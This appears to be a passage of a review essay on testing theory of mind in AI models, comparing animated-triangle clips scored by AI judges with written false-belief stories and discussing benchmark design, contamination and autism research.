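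Three clips are a very small sample, and the results for the other formats are erratic. Tiling sixteen frames at full resolution instead of reduced resolution cut the similarity from 85.8 to 48.2 per cent, and it is hard to see why sharper pictures would make a grid less like a video. Supplying 32 separate frames gave a worse match than 16, but 64 gave the best match of all. Zhang and colleagues ran only the three most promising formats more than once, so some of these differences are probably noise.

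Even if the 85.8 per cent figure is accepted, it allows for sizeable errors. For intentionality, the grid's similarity was 85.2 per cent, an average difference of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. That is larger than the 0.59-point gap between the nine models and the autistic adults, though much smaller than the two-point gap between the models and the typical adults. The paper reports only how similar the scores were, not whether video produced better descriptions than the grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro is missing from the list of nine models, although the appendix describes it as one of them. Nobody has compared stills with video for the nine models themselves.

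Numbering the frames also affected the models' scores. With numbered frames, five of the nine models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Qwen 3.5 Plus and both Gemini models) gave the mental clips the highest median intentionality score, the goal-directed clips the next highest and the random clips the lowest. None of the nine did so without the numbers. Zhang and colleagues infer that these five had struggled to work out the order of the unnumbered frames.

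The improvement was small. The panel's mean intentionality score on the mental clips rose from 2.25 to 2.31. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the expected ranking because its medians fell from 3 to 2 on the goal-directed clips and from 2 to 1.5 on the random ones, while its score on the mental clips stayed at 3. With only four clips in each condition, one or two descriptions can change a ranking.

Numbering the frames helped these models, but reversing the numbers did not hurt them. One possible reason is that numbers make it clear that the grid shows the same two triangles at sixteen moments, not thirty-two triangles or an unordered set of pictures. A model could then follow each triangle from one frame to the next. Neighbouring frames remain neighbours when the numbers are reversed, so this benefit does not depend on the direction of time.

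The models also saw shorter clips than earlier human participants did. The clips came from Dureux, Zanini and colleagues (2023), who had cut each one from about 40 seconds to 19.5 for *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets*. If an animation takes 40 seconds to show a triangle winning its partner's trust, cutting it could remove a moment that viewers need to understand the rest.

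The short clips still affect people in the expected way. In eleven adults, fixations (the time the eye rests on one spot) averaged 433 milliseconds on the mental clips, 280 on the goal-directed ones and 308 on the random ones. Brain activity in ten adults resembled that of 496 people who had watched shortened versions in another project. Dureux and colleagues measured gaze and brain activity but did not score descriptions, so nobody knows whether typical adults would still average 4.3 for intentionality on the short versions. They might well score lower on sixteen stills. Giving the numbered grids to a few dozen people would answer this at little cost and provide a much fairer standard for the models than scores from 2002.

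### The judges and the human norms

The scoring also differs, because people rated the human descriptions but only AI judges have rated the models'. Zhang and colleagues tested the judges on fourteen examples with known scores from Castelli's two papers (five transcripts and nine short phrases). All three judges came within half a point of the known score on every example and gave identical scores on each of five repeats. But the published examples are cleaner than the rambling descriptions that models write, and they may have been in the judges' training data.

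Small changes to the judges' instructions had little effect on the scores. An early version of the prompt included typical adults' scores for each kind of clip, which could have biased the judges towards those scores. Removing them lowered the panel's intentionality score on the mental clips from 2.46 to 2.31. Excluding cases where a judge scored a model from its own family did not change the median intentionality score in any condition. Judging error could explain the whole gap between the models and typical adults only if the judges marked the models two points too low. That is unlikely given their good results on the examples, though an error of half a point is more plausible.

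The appropriateness scale is a bigger problem. The AI judges scored answers out of 3, while the human means from 2002 probably come from the version that ends at 2. The distances reported by Zhang and colleagues support this suspicion, because they imply that typical adults averaged about 1.7 on the mental clips, 1.7 on the goal-directed clips and 1.8 on the random ones. Those scores are excellent out of 2, but out of 3 they would mean that healthy adults got little more than half marks even for saying that two triangles were moving aimlessly. The AI models averaged 2.57 on the random clips.

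If the human scores are out of 2, the models' scores must be reduced by a third before the two are compared. This strengthens the result on the mental clips, where the models' appropriateness becomes 0.63 and their distance from the typical adults grows from 2.13 to about 2.26. But it reverses the result on the goal-directed clips. The models' appropriateness there becomes 1.32, which puts them closer to the autistic adults (about 0.43 away) than to the typical adults (about 0.57 away). The models also become closer to the autistic group on the random clips. Zhang and colleagues stress that the models came closer to the autistic group only on the mental clips, but that contrast may result from mismatched scales.

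Intentionality runs from 0 to 5 in both sets of scores, so this problem does not affect the comparison of intentionality. The most reliable result is that the models fell short by two points on the mental clips but by less than half a point on the goal-directed ones.

The Transmitter reports that viewers do not always see what the animator intended, so a model might also lose marks for a description that many people would accept.

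### How far people rely on cues

If typical adults also relied heavily on visible features, a system's use of them would not show that it was poor at reading minds. Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*, tested which features matter. They had 51 people make animations by dragging two triangles across a touchscreen that recorded their positions 133 times a second. Each animation was meant to show mocking, seducing, surprising, following or fighting. Another 37 people watched eight animations for each word and rated how well each animation fitted each of the five words. They also made their own animations.

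One feature studied was jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A triangle that stops and starts abruptly has more jerk than one that glides. Viewers were better at recognising mocking, seducing and surprising when the movement was smooth. The effect was reversed for following and fighting, mainly because jerky fights were easier to recognise.

Viewers also did better when an animation's jerk was close to the jerk in their own version of the same word, most clearly for mocking. The amount of rotation and, for the three mental words, acceleration had similar effects. Schuster and colleagues suggest that people may understand a movement partly by relating it to how they would make it themselves. Another possible explanation is that people have learned which movements go with "mocking" partly by watching their own movements, and apply the label to anything that looks similar.

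A statistical model with ten features explained 37 per cent of the variation in how accurately viewers recognised animations that were not used to fit it. The most important feature was whether the animation showed a mental or a non-mental word, so the figure does not reflect movement alone. Viewers found the mental words considerably harder to recognise. The other features included rotation, acceleration, jerk, speed, the shape of the path and how much the two triangles moved at the same time.

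Other studies also find plenty of information in simple features. Schuster and colleagues cite a study by Roux and colleagues in which the random, goal-directed and mental clips had clearly different paths, so a viewer could in principle sort the clips by the shape of the paths. According to Torabian and colleagues, an earlier program used only the triangles' rotation and the distance between them, and predicted how people would label actions such as pushing, tickling, arguing and flirting.

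Torabian and colleagues looked for such features in the brain. They scanned 30 people watching the hundred TriangleCOPA animations and checked which animations produced similar patterns of activity. Then they tried to predict those similarities from the speed of the shapes, the distance between them, and the words 79 students had chosen to describe each animation.

Distance made the largest unique contribution in several areas in and around the right temporoparietal junction, a region researchers often link to thinking about other people's beliefs. The students' free descriptions also explained a good deal, and they captured something different from distance, because animations with similar distances did not generally have similar descriptions. Labels from a fixed list of interactions, such as "help", "argue" and "competition", explained much less. In the angular gyrus, part of the same region,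 the words "unexpected" and "surprising" did better than the other labels on the list.

A brain region that responds to the distance between shapes could be recognising only a visual cue. But the shapes have to come close to each other to talk, hug or fight, so distance would correlate with almost any thought a viewer had about them. The study's percentages are shares of the activity that all the predictors together could explain, not of all activity.

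Torabian and colleagues describe an older experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which people watched the same animations twice, attending once to the shapes' social behaviour and once to their speed and paths. Activity in these regions was higher when people attended to the social behaviour. Since the visual cues were the same both times, they cannot explain the difference on their own.

Monkeys can notice a difference between the clips without anyone supposing that they understand coaxing. Dureux and colleagues showed the same twelve clips to eleven marmosets. The animals spent more time looking at the big red triangle in the mental clips than in the others, and in six of the marmosets many brain areas, including visual ones, responded more to mental clips than to random ones. Unlike the human viewers, the marmosets treated goal-directed and random clips alike. Dureux and colleagues warn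 that these results don't necessarily mean that marmosets attribute mental states as people do. Earlier studies of macaques had found no difference in their responses to the clips.

Most of the features that predict human judgements, such as average distance, speed, rotation and jerk, would be the same if the clip were played in reverse. A system that uses these features would therefore normally score about the same on reversed clips. If people rely on them too, an AI model's unchanged score does not show that it relies on cues more than people do.

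Second, the grid of stills preserves only some of these features. A model can measure the distance between two triangles in any frame, but because the frames are more than a second apart, it can only guess at acceleration and cannot measure jerk. Acceleration and jerk were the two features that best predicted how well people recognised mocking, seducing and surprising. The models therefore lacked some of the cues that make the mental clips intelligible to people, which would hurt their performance on those clips whether they inferred mental states or merely matched cues to labels. Recognition of chases and fights probably suffers less, because two triangles that are close together in frame after frame already suggest some kind of interaction.

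### What a low score can show

Poor vision can cause a low score here, as it can on the TriangleCOPA frames. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to infer mental states from movement. If it has this ability and perceives the clips properly, it has a 10 per cent chance of a low score. If it lacks the ability or does not perceive the movement, the chance is 95 per cent.

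If the model definitely perceives the clips, a low score reduces the probability that it can infer mental states from 50 per cent to about 10. If it perceives only three clips in ten, a low score reduces that probability only to about 42 per cent, so the testers learn very little about the ability.

Testers could easily check perception separately by asking which triangle is inside the enclosure in the fifth frame, whether it ever leaves, and which triangle moves first. Zhang and colleagues ran a control for the Director Task to check that the models could see the objects and follow the instructions, but they report no similar control for the triangles. If a model answered these perception questions correctly and still wrote "two triangles move around a box", that would be much stronger evidence of a missing ability than any of the present scores.

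Even that model might be able to infer motives that it didn't mention. It was asked only what happens in the animation, and a model trained to describe pictures literally may leave out motives unless asked about them. GPT-4V, for example, did better on the written TriangleCOPA questions when prompted to treat the shapes as people, though perhaps partly because it refused less often. Asking each model afterwards why the big triangle behaved as it did would help to show whether it couldn't infer the motive or just didn't mention it. The question would have to avoid words such as "coax", which would reveal the answer.

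The nine models' results are therefore better evidence about a whole system, including its vision and how it tends to describe things, than about any one ability. Given sixteen stills and a neutral question, these models seldom described one triangle as trying to change another's mind. A newer model with better vision might do so far more often. It would then need to be tested with the same controls, because if it described coaxing equally well from frames in the right order, frames in reverse and a single frame, its description would not be based on what the triangles do.

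## False-belief stories and what small changes do to the answers

The main doubt about the animation results is whether models fail because of poor vision. Written false-belief stories avoid this problem because the model only has to read. Researchers have argued over such stories since February 2023, mostly about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so their scores no longer show what the best models can do. The argument also produced a method that is still useful, in which researchers change one detail of a story so that the right answer changes, then check whether the model's answer changes too.

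### The first claim

Kosinski (2023) proposed in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that theory of mind may have emerged in language models without anyone designing it. He reasoned that text is full of characters who hold different beliefs, so a system that learns to predict text would benefit from keeping track of those beliefs.

He tested this with 40 tasks, half about containers with unexpected contents and half about moved objects. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021. The models' training data ended before September of that year, so it is unlikely to include these exact stories. In one of them, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, cannot see what is inside and reads the label. The model then completes the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". In the first version of the study, davinci-003,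 a form of GPT-3.5 from November 2022, solved 90 per cent of the tasks.

In that version, the character was wrong about the facts in every story, so a model could do well by assuming that characters are always wrong.

### Ullman's altered stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made four changes to each of two stories from Kosinski. The first is the story about Sam. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box before leaving for work. Ullman gave the altered stories to GPT-3.5 and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word.

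| Change to the story | Why the right answer changes | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam can see the popcorn | "Chocolate", 95% |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | "Chocolate", 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | She knows the label is wrong | "Chocolate", 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | She knows what she put in it | "Chocolate", 87% |
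| The cat's containers are transparent | John can see the cat when he comes in | Where he left it, 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John can see the cat when he comes in | Where he left it, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | John expects the cat to be in the box | Where he left it, 97% |
| The question is about what Mark thinks | Mark moved the cat himself | Where John left it, 99% |

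Two of these stories are less clear-cut than the rest. When Sam cannot read, she has no way of knowing what the bag holds, so "popcorn" is not quite right either, and Ullman asks only that the model avoid "chocolate". The story with the phone call still ends with the statement that John does not know what happened while he was away, even though the call told him. In the story with the glass chest, John might walk in without noticing the cat, but GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when the story had him look carefully around the room.

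GPT-3.5's answers were also inconsistent with each other. In the story with the transparent bag, Ullman added that Sam was delighted to have found it and asked what she loves eating. GPT-3.5 now favoured popcorn over chocolate, by 58 per cent to 36. Its answers therefore described someone who believes she has found chocolate and is delighted because she loves popcorn. (Ullman first reported "chocolate" for this question too, but later traced that result to an extra space he had typed in the story.) In the story about Mark, GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability that he thinks the cat is in the basket, but only a 54 per cent probability that he looks for it there.

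Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small products, and its score of more than 99 per cent does not mean that it has almost learned to multiply.

### The same changes across more stories

Eight examples from two stories could be unrepresentative. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) therefore applied Ullman's changes across Kosinski's stories. Their set of 183 examples also includes the original stories and some in which the character's belief is true. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner.

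GPT-4 answered 97.5 per cent of the belief questions correctly on the unaltered moved-object stories. It scored 83.3 per cent when someone the character trusted had reported the move, and 68.8 per cent when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It got every question wrong when the containers were transparent or the object lay on top of them.

An older model, davinci-002, had scored higher than the newer models, with 66.7 per cent for transparent containers and 71.4 per cent for objects on top. But the older models were worse at the unaltered stories. A model that often just names the object's real position will fail those and get many of the altered ones right by accident. Davinci-002's higher scores therefore do not show that it considered what the character could see, or that newer models had learned the standard story too thoroughly to depart from it.

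The 73 moved-object examples fall into five categories, so each percentage comes from few stories. Shapira and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes replied "both" or "none of the above" when they had to pick one option. Some of GPT-4's errors may therefore be refusals to choose, though the researchers repeated the tests and got similar results.

They suggest two reasons for the failures that have little to do with understanding minds. People seldom write stories in which someone sees a thing and correctly believes it is there, so a model trained on human writing may expect the more surprising ending. Developers also train models to be cooperative, which may lead a model to treat every detail as important, including a label the character cannot read.

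### Kosinski's controls

In 2023 Kosinski rewrote his stories in response to reviewers and added three true-belief controls to each. In the popcorn controls, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes him. In the cat controls, John sees the cat being moved, or hears about it afterwards, or Mark puts the cat back where it was. He also swapped the two foods or the two containers in all four versions, which gave eight stories per task. After each story Kosinski asked one question about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve the task. Someone guessing between two answers would do that about once in 65,000 attempts.

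GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks (90 per cent of those about unexpected contents and 60 per cent of those about moved objects). Two versions of GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent, davinci-002 solved 5 per cent, and the smaller and older models solved none. Kosinski used a meta-analysis of 178 studies to compare GPT-4 with six-year-olds, although studies of children usually use less strict scoring. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), keeps the main figures but has more cautious wording, referring to a "ToM-like ability" that may have emerged.

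The score of davinci-003 fell from 90 to 60 per cent when Kosinski rewrote the stories, and then to 20 per cent when he added the controls. It got at least one control wrong in two-thirds of the tasks it would otherwise have solved, as one would expect from a model that assumes characters are mistaken. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 per cent, so that assumption cannot explain its success.

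Kosinski also replied to Ullman that eight examples cannot show how often a model fails, and that a failure may have nothing to do with theory of mind. He compared such a failure to poor children getting an intelligence-test question wrong because they did not know what a regatta was. A model might likewise fail the story about the transparent bag because it does not understand transparency.

The objection that too few stories had been tested became weaker once Shapira and colleagues found the same failures in a larger set. In Kosinski's own results, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" in 99.6 per cent of its completions when the cousin had told Sam about the bag, and in 88.5 per cent when Sam had opened it and looked inside. GPT-4 could use the fact that a character had looked or had been told the truth when this was stated in the story. It failed mostly when it had to infer that the character could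 see what was there.

Kosinski argues that readers must either accept false-belief tests as valid and credit the models that pass with theory of mind, or reject that conclusion and doubt what the tests show about people. Ullman thinks there is a third option. A test can be a good measure for children and a poor one for language models, because children encounter far less text and we have other reasons to think their minds work differently. When judging how a person reached their answers to a test, it is reasonable to use what else we know about them.

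### People on the altered stories

Both Ullman and Shapira's group assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving the stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models also did poorly, as in the earlier studies. According to a later review by Hu, Sosa and Ullman, the models did significantly worse than the people.

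This control was part of a larger comparison between 1,907 people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2. The main tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, "strange stories" about lies and misdirection, and faux pas. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. People and models alike scored near the maximum on unaltered false-belief stories, including new ones the researchers wrote to guard against memorisation. GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except faux pas.

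In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa says they are horrible and she hopes Jill will replace them. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 usually replied that there was not enough information to tell. It said the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right. It could reach the expected conclusion, but usually did not state it in reply to the original question.

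The largest version of LLaMA2 scored better than people on the original faux pas test, where the expected answer is always that the speaker did not know. Follow-up stories that varied how likely the speaker was to know suggested that the model simply tended to answer that the speaker did not know. Unlike GPT-4, which scored low despite making the correct inference, LLaMA2 may therefore have scored high without making one.

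### Seeing without recognising

Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models failed the altered stories because they stuck to a familiar script or because they overlooked a physical fact, such as transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024). They took 14 stories about transparent containers with false labels and added one missing step at a time. In a typical story, Anna is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Each model answered each version 20 times.

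| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the transparent container | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She then looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She then looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
| She then looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

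These results fit poorly with Kosinski's suggestion about transparency. Telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, but telling it that Anna recognised the contents helped. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did not infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what it holds.

They also conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the stories to ones it had seen in training, since the added sentences did not make them more like the standard version, but this is only partly convincing. "Recognises what is inside" nearly states Anna's belief, so the model had little left to infer. The version with "visualises" also contains "what is inside", and it raised the score from 40 to 56 per cent, so some of the improvement may come from drawing attention to the contents. The further rise to 90 per cent is harder to attribute to wording alone.

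Whether the missing step counts against theory of mind depends on how broadly one defines the term. Pi and colleagues consider the connection between seeing and knowing a crucial part of theory of mind, and false-belief tests rely on it, since Sally is wrong about where her marble is only because she did not see it move. The missing step could also be called a gap in general knowledge about objects and eyes, but such a gap cannot explain all of Ullman's results. A reader needs no physics to realise that Sam knows what she put in the bag, or that someone who cannot read learns nothing from a label.

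Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, accept much of the criticism of altered stories, including Ullman's own stories. Each alteration adds something the reader has to understand or remember, and a model may fail because of that addition. They recommend that testers list these extra demands, check separately that a model can meet them, and measure how well people do instead of assuming they answer perfectly.

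Their review also points to a difference between watching a scene and reading a story. Children originally watched puppets act out Sally's mistake, and could ignore irrelevant details. In a written story, the writer has chosen each detail, so a reader looks for a reason it was included. One of the altered stories that Shapira and colleagues used describes a hard drive of audio files whose label, "confusingly", says "video files". That word leads the reader to expect a character who gets confused, even though her boss then tells her to ignore the label.

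Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Kosinski's results bear mainly on whether a model gives the answers people give, and Ullman's on whether it reaches them by a similar process, so both can be right. The more recent review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still treats Ullman's result as the more fundamental challenge, but adds that models correct many of their errors once the story spells out what follows from the altered detail.

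### Stating a belief and using it

If a model understands that beliefs guide behaviour, it should also be able to use a belief to predict what someone will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, such as one in which a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might alert a model to what is being tested. Three questions follow:

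- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- If she paid, was that reasonable?

The researchers have since extended the study to 21 models, including GPT-5 and several models that work through a problem at length before answering. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would average 50 per cent. The scores of four smaller or older models show the pattern:

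| Correct answers | Awareness | Next action | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

Larger models did better but showed the same gap. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored above 95 per cent on questions about awareness, but at least 30 per cent lower on questions about the next action. Only o1-preview, one of the models that reason at length, scored above 80 per cent on the next action, with 84.1 per cent.

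Guessing between two answers would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 15 or 20 per cent shows a consistent error. These models predicted and judged Mary's behaviour as if she knew about the mould, shortly after stating in a separate answer that she did not. Ullman's stories produced the reverse error, in which the model attributed a false belief to someone who knew the truth. GPT-4 made both errors, treating characters as ignorant when a story looked like a standard false-belief test and as informed when it did not. Reliance on a narrative template explains both errors well, because the model would attribute a mistaken belief only when the story contained the template's usual elements, such as a misleading label or someone leaving the room.

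The wording may again be partly responsible. If half of a very short story is about mould, a reader may expect the mould to affect what happens next. But people reading the same stories would have the same reason to expect this, and Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently. The researchers also kept a story only if three trained annotators agreed that someone who did not know the key fact would be likely to take the intended next action.

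Muchovej and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in GPT-4o, which often did not predict an action from the belief or desire it had inferred from that action. In a stricter check, they applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's predictions of what a character would do. This gave the beliefs and desires it should infer from each action if it used the same model of behaviour for both tasks. Its actual inferences did not match these.

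The rules that combine beliefs, desires and effort fitted GPT-4o's predictions less well in the film-festival setting than in the box-and-basket setting. The next best set of rules for the film festival ignored beliefs. When GPT-4o had to infer a belief and a desire together, its answers in the two settings correlated at only 0.39.

GPT-4o may therefore have had many separate ways of handling beliefs instead of one general understanding of them. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to behave similarly. The o1-preview result is a reason for caution, because a model that writes out intermediate steps may state the character's belief and then use it, even if it would not make that connection when answering immediately.

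Newer models score so high on the standard stories that the stories are almost useless for comparing them. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models, including GPT-5.1, more than 8,000 questions of 46 types. On the types that earlier tests had used, most questions had average scores between 90 and 100 per cent. Scores on the new types varied much more. On questions about what another person perceives, the median was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. This suggests that the models shared some systematic error, or that they read the questions differently from the people who wrote them.

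### What right and wrong answers support

A model could answer an unaltered story correctly by inferring mental states, by following a narrative template, or by the written equivalent of cue recognition, such as naming whatever is on the label. Kosinski's controls make the label rule unlikely for GPT-4, which answered "popcorn" when Sam had looked inside a bag still labelled "chocolate". They do not rule out a template with a few conditions, such as "a character who has looked or been told knows the truth".

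Wrong answers to altered stories are evidence against mental-state inference, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often capable readers make the same mistakes. Suppose the chances are even that a model infers beliefs or relies on a template. It might fail half of the altered stories if it infers beliefs as well as the people Strachan and colleagues tested, and nine in ten if it relies on a template. One failure would then reduce the probability that it infers beliefs from 50 to 36 per cent, and five independent failures would reduce it to about 5 per cent.

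GPT-4 failed many stories, but its failures were not independent. If it did not infer that someone looking at a transparent container knows what is inside, it would get every such story wrong for the same reason, so ten of those failures are little more evidence than one. Failures on different changes are more informative, because a missing fact about transparency cannot explain why a model answers that someone has forgotten what she put in a bag. GPT-3.5 failed all eight of Ullman's changes, which is strong evidence that it relied on the form of the story. GPT-4 did fairly well on trusted testimony and very badly on transparent containers, which suggests a patchier ability.

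### When the altered stories become familiar

A right answer to an altered story is good evidence that a model infers mental states only if the model has not also learned the alteration. Ullman warned that models could absorb any published list of alterations, and he apologised in a footnote for probably making things harder for future researchers. His stories have been public since February 2023. Later papers have reprinted the one about the transparent bag, along with the answer and an explanation of why earlier models got it wrong.

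A right answer to an altered story is weaker evidence that a model infers beliefs if the model may have trained on that alteration. Suppose a model is equally likely to infer beliefs or use templates, and that inference gives the right answer nine times in ten. A template that does not cover the alteration succeeds only one time in ten, but training on the alteration could raise this to nine in ten. If the model certainly did not train on the alteration, a right answer raises the probability that it infers beliefs from 50 to 90 per cent. If there is an even chance that it did, the probability rises to 64 per cent. If it certainly did, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

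Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these applies. Shapira and colleagues found that models scored best on the oldest sets of questions, which may be easier or may have had more time to enter the training data. They also note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test questions from BIG-bench, a large public collection. Hu and colleagues add that companies that keep updating a model may correct each published failure individually, much as someone could fill in missing entries in a multiplication table without learning to multiply. They call this "training away" and recommend testing openly available models that no longer change.

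However, public questions do not guarantee good scores. The SimpleToM stories were available before GPT-5 came out, yet GPT-5 was still much worse at predicting characters' actions than at recognising what they knew. Failing a public test can therefore still be informative, even when passing it no longer is.

Testers can also change an altered story again. Suppose the cat is in a transparent box, but John comes home during a power cut and cannot see anything in the room. He should again look in the chest, where he left the cat. A model that keeps track of what John can see will give that answer, but one that has only learned that transparent containers reveal their contents will answer that he looks in the box.

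## Whether success on one test carries over to the other

A model that correctly predicts where a character with a false belief will look in one written story might still fail to identify that one animated triangle is coaxing another. Whether a good score on one test predicts a good score on the other depends on how much the tests have in common.

### What each test asks for

| | Animated triangles | False-belief stories |
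|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Mostly intentions, such as wanting to coax or mock | A belief that differs from the facts |
| Question | "What happens?", answered freely | A fixed question, usually with two possible answers |
| Material | Silent movement | Words, sometimes with pictures |
| Correct answer | The script the animators had in mind | Follows from what the character saw or heard |
| Guessing | Earns little on free descriptions | Right about half the time |
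| Likely presence in training data | Few clips, some written summaries of them | Many stories, often with answers and explanations |

A viewer can describe the coaxing clip perfectly without attributing a false belief, since neither triangle needs to have one. The clip in which one triangle surprises the other comes closer to Sally's story, because a triangle that knew what was coming would not be surprised.

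The form of the question also matters, because the triangles test doesn't prompt viewers to mention minds. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, which used the four mental clips, describes them as measuring spontaneous mental-state attribution. Wilson, in *Do animated triangles reveal a marked difficulty among autistic people*, contrasts the animations with tests that explicitly ask people to interpret mental states. Moessnang, Baumeister and colleagues (2020), in *Social brain activation during mentalizing in a large autism cohort*, say the animations draw on an immediate tendency to see minds in moving shapes.

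For a language model, the stories are also far more familiar. Most of the 58 papers in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) that tested machines used false-belief tests, usually the Sally story or the one about the sweet packet. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) reports that researchers mostly attributed models' success to such tests being in the training data. Kosinski's newly written stories protect against a model recalling the exact wording, but not the general form.

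The triangle clips appear less in training data than false-belief tests do, but scientific papers describe the clips in words. A model that recognised the red and blue triangles could reproduce the answer "coaxing" from those papers without tracking the movement. The models' low scores on the mental clips suggest that this seldom happened.

### The argument from a single capacity

If theory of mind is a single capacity, both tests measure it, and nothing else in either test limits the score, then anyone who does well on one test should do well on the other. On these assumptions, a system that passes only the false-belief stories must have answered them without using theory of mind, perhaps by following a narrative template.

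Each of these assumptions is doubtful. Neither test measures theory of mind alone, since a viewer can describe a chase without attributing mental states, and a reader can answer questions about Sally's story from a template. Theory of mind also may not be a single capacity. Zhang and colleagues distinguish several abilities, and hold that someone can have some without the others: perspective-taking, intention attribution, false-belief reasoning, understanding of emotions, and beliefs about other people's beliefs. People may do well on all of them because they have one general method, or because separate skills usually develop together.

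The weakest assumption is that nothing else limits the score. Someone watching the animations also needs to follow the movement and find words for it, and someone reading a false-belief story needs to remember who left the room. Chance also affects both scores. Even if two tests measure the same thing, their scores should correlate only at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Among the Danish adolescents that Andersen and colleagues tested, Cronbach's alpha for appropriateness on the mental clips was 0.54. For a false-belief test with a hypothetical reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation would be √(0.54 × 0.7), or about 0.61. The correlation could be much lower if nearly everyone passes the false-belief test, as most adults do.

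Similar results on the two tests would not be enough to show that both measure a shared capacity for reading minds. People who reason well and speak fluently may do well on both for that reason alone, and larger AI models tend to do better at many unrelated tasks. A correlation between the tests would be evidence of a shared capacity only if it were stronger than each test's correlation with tasks that have nothing to do with minds.

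### People who pass one test and struggle with the other

Some autistic adults do well on false-belief tests, but animated shapes have caused more difficulty. The Transmitter's *‘Mind blindness’ affects moral reasoning in autism* describes a study in which 24 autistic adults with IQs of 120 or above easily passed a false-belief test. In *Attributing social meaning to ambiguous visual stimuli in higher-functioning autism* (2000), 60 people with IQs in the normal range described Heider and Simmel's film. Twenty had autism, 20 had Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis, and 20 had neither. The autistic and Asperger groups mentioned only about a quarter of the social elements in the story, and a third of what they attributed to the shapes was irrelevant to the plot.

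The studies tested different people, so the results show a mismatch between groups, not within individuals. The mismatch could have several causes.

One possible explanation for the mismatch is that the false-belief stories are too easy. *Another advanced test of theory of mind* points out that even second-order tests, which ask what one person thinks another person thinks, reach their ceiling at a mental age of about six. Even if both tests draw on a single capacity, an adult in whom it is somewhat limited could therefore pass Sally's story and still struggle with the mental clips. On this explanation, the reverse should not happen. Someone who described the mental clips well but failed Sally's story, despite understanding its words, would be much stronger evidence of two separate capacities.

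Another possible cause is that autistic adults have learned a different way of answering the stories. Uta Frith, who helped create the animations, tells The Transmitter that highly intelligent autistic people learn to use logic to answer correctly. The Transmitter's *Eye-tracking brings focus to 'theory of mind'* similarly describes deliberate reasoning learned through years of practice. But someone who works out from what Sally saw that she must be wrong is still reasoning about her belief. If this reasoning is slow and needs a prompt, it may help with a written question but be of little use during a 40-second animation. A person who reasons this way would then infer mental states on one test but not on the other.

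The difficulty may also lie in the way the triangles move. Non-autistic people made the animations in most earlier studies. Edey and colleagues therefore asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make their own, and found that the autistic adults used jerkier movements. Each group had trouble interpreting the other's animations. Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, repeated the experiment with 49 people in Britain and 48 in Japan. British non-autistic viewers again did worse on animations by autistic people, but the Japanese groups showed no such difference.

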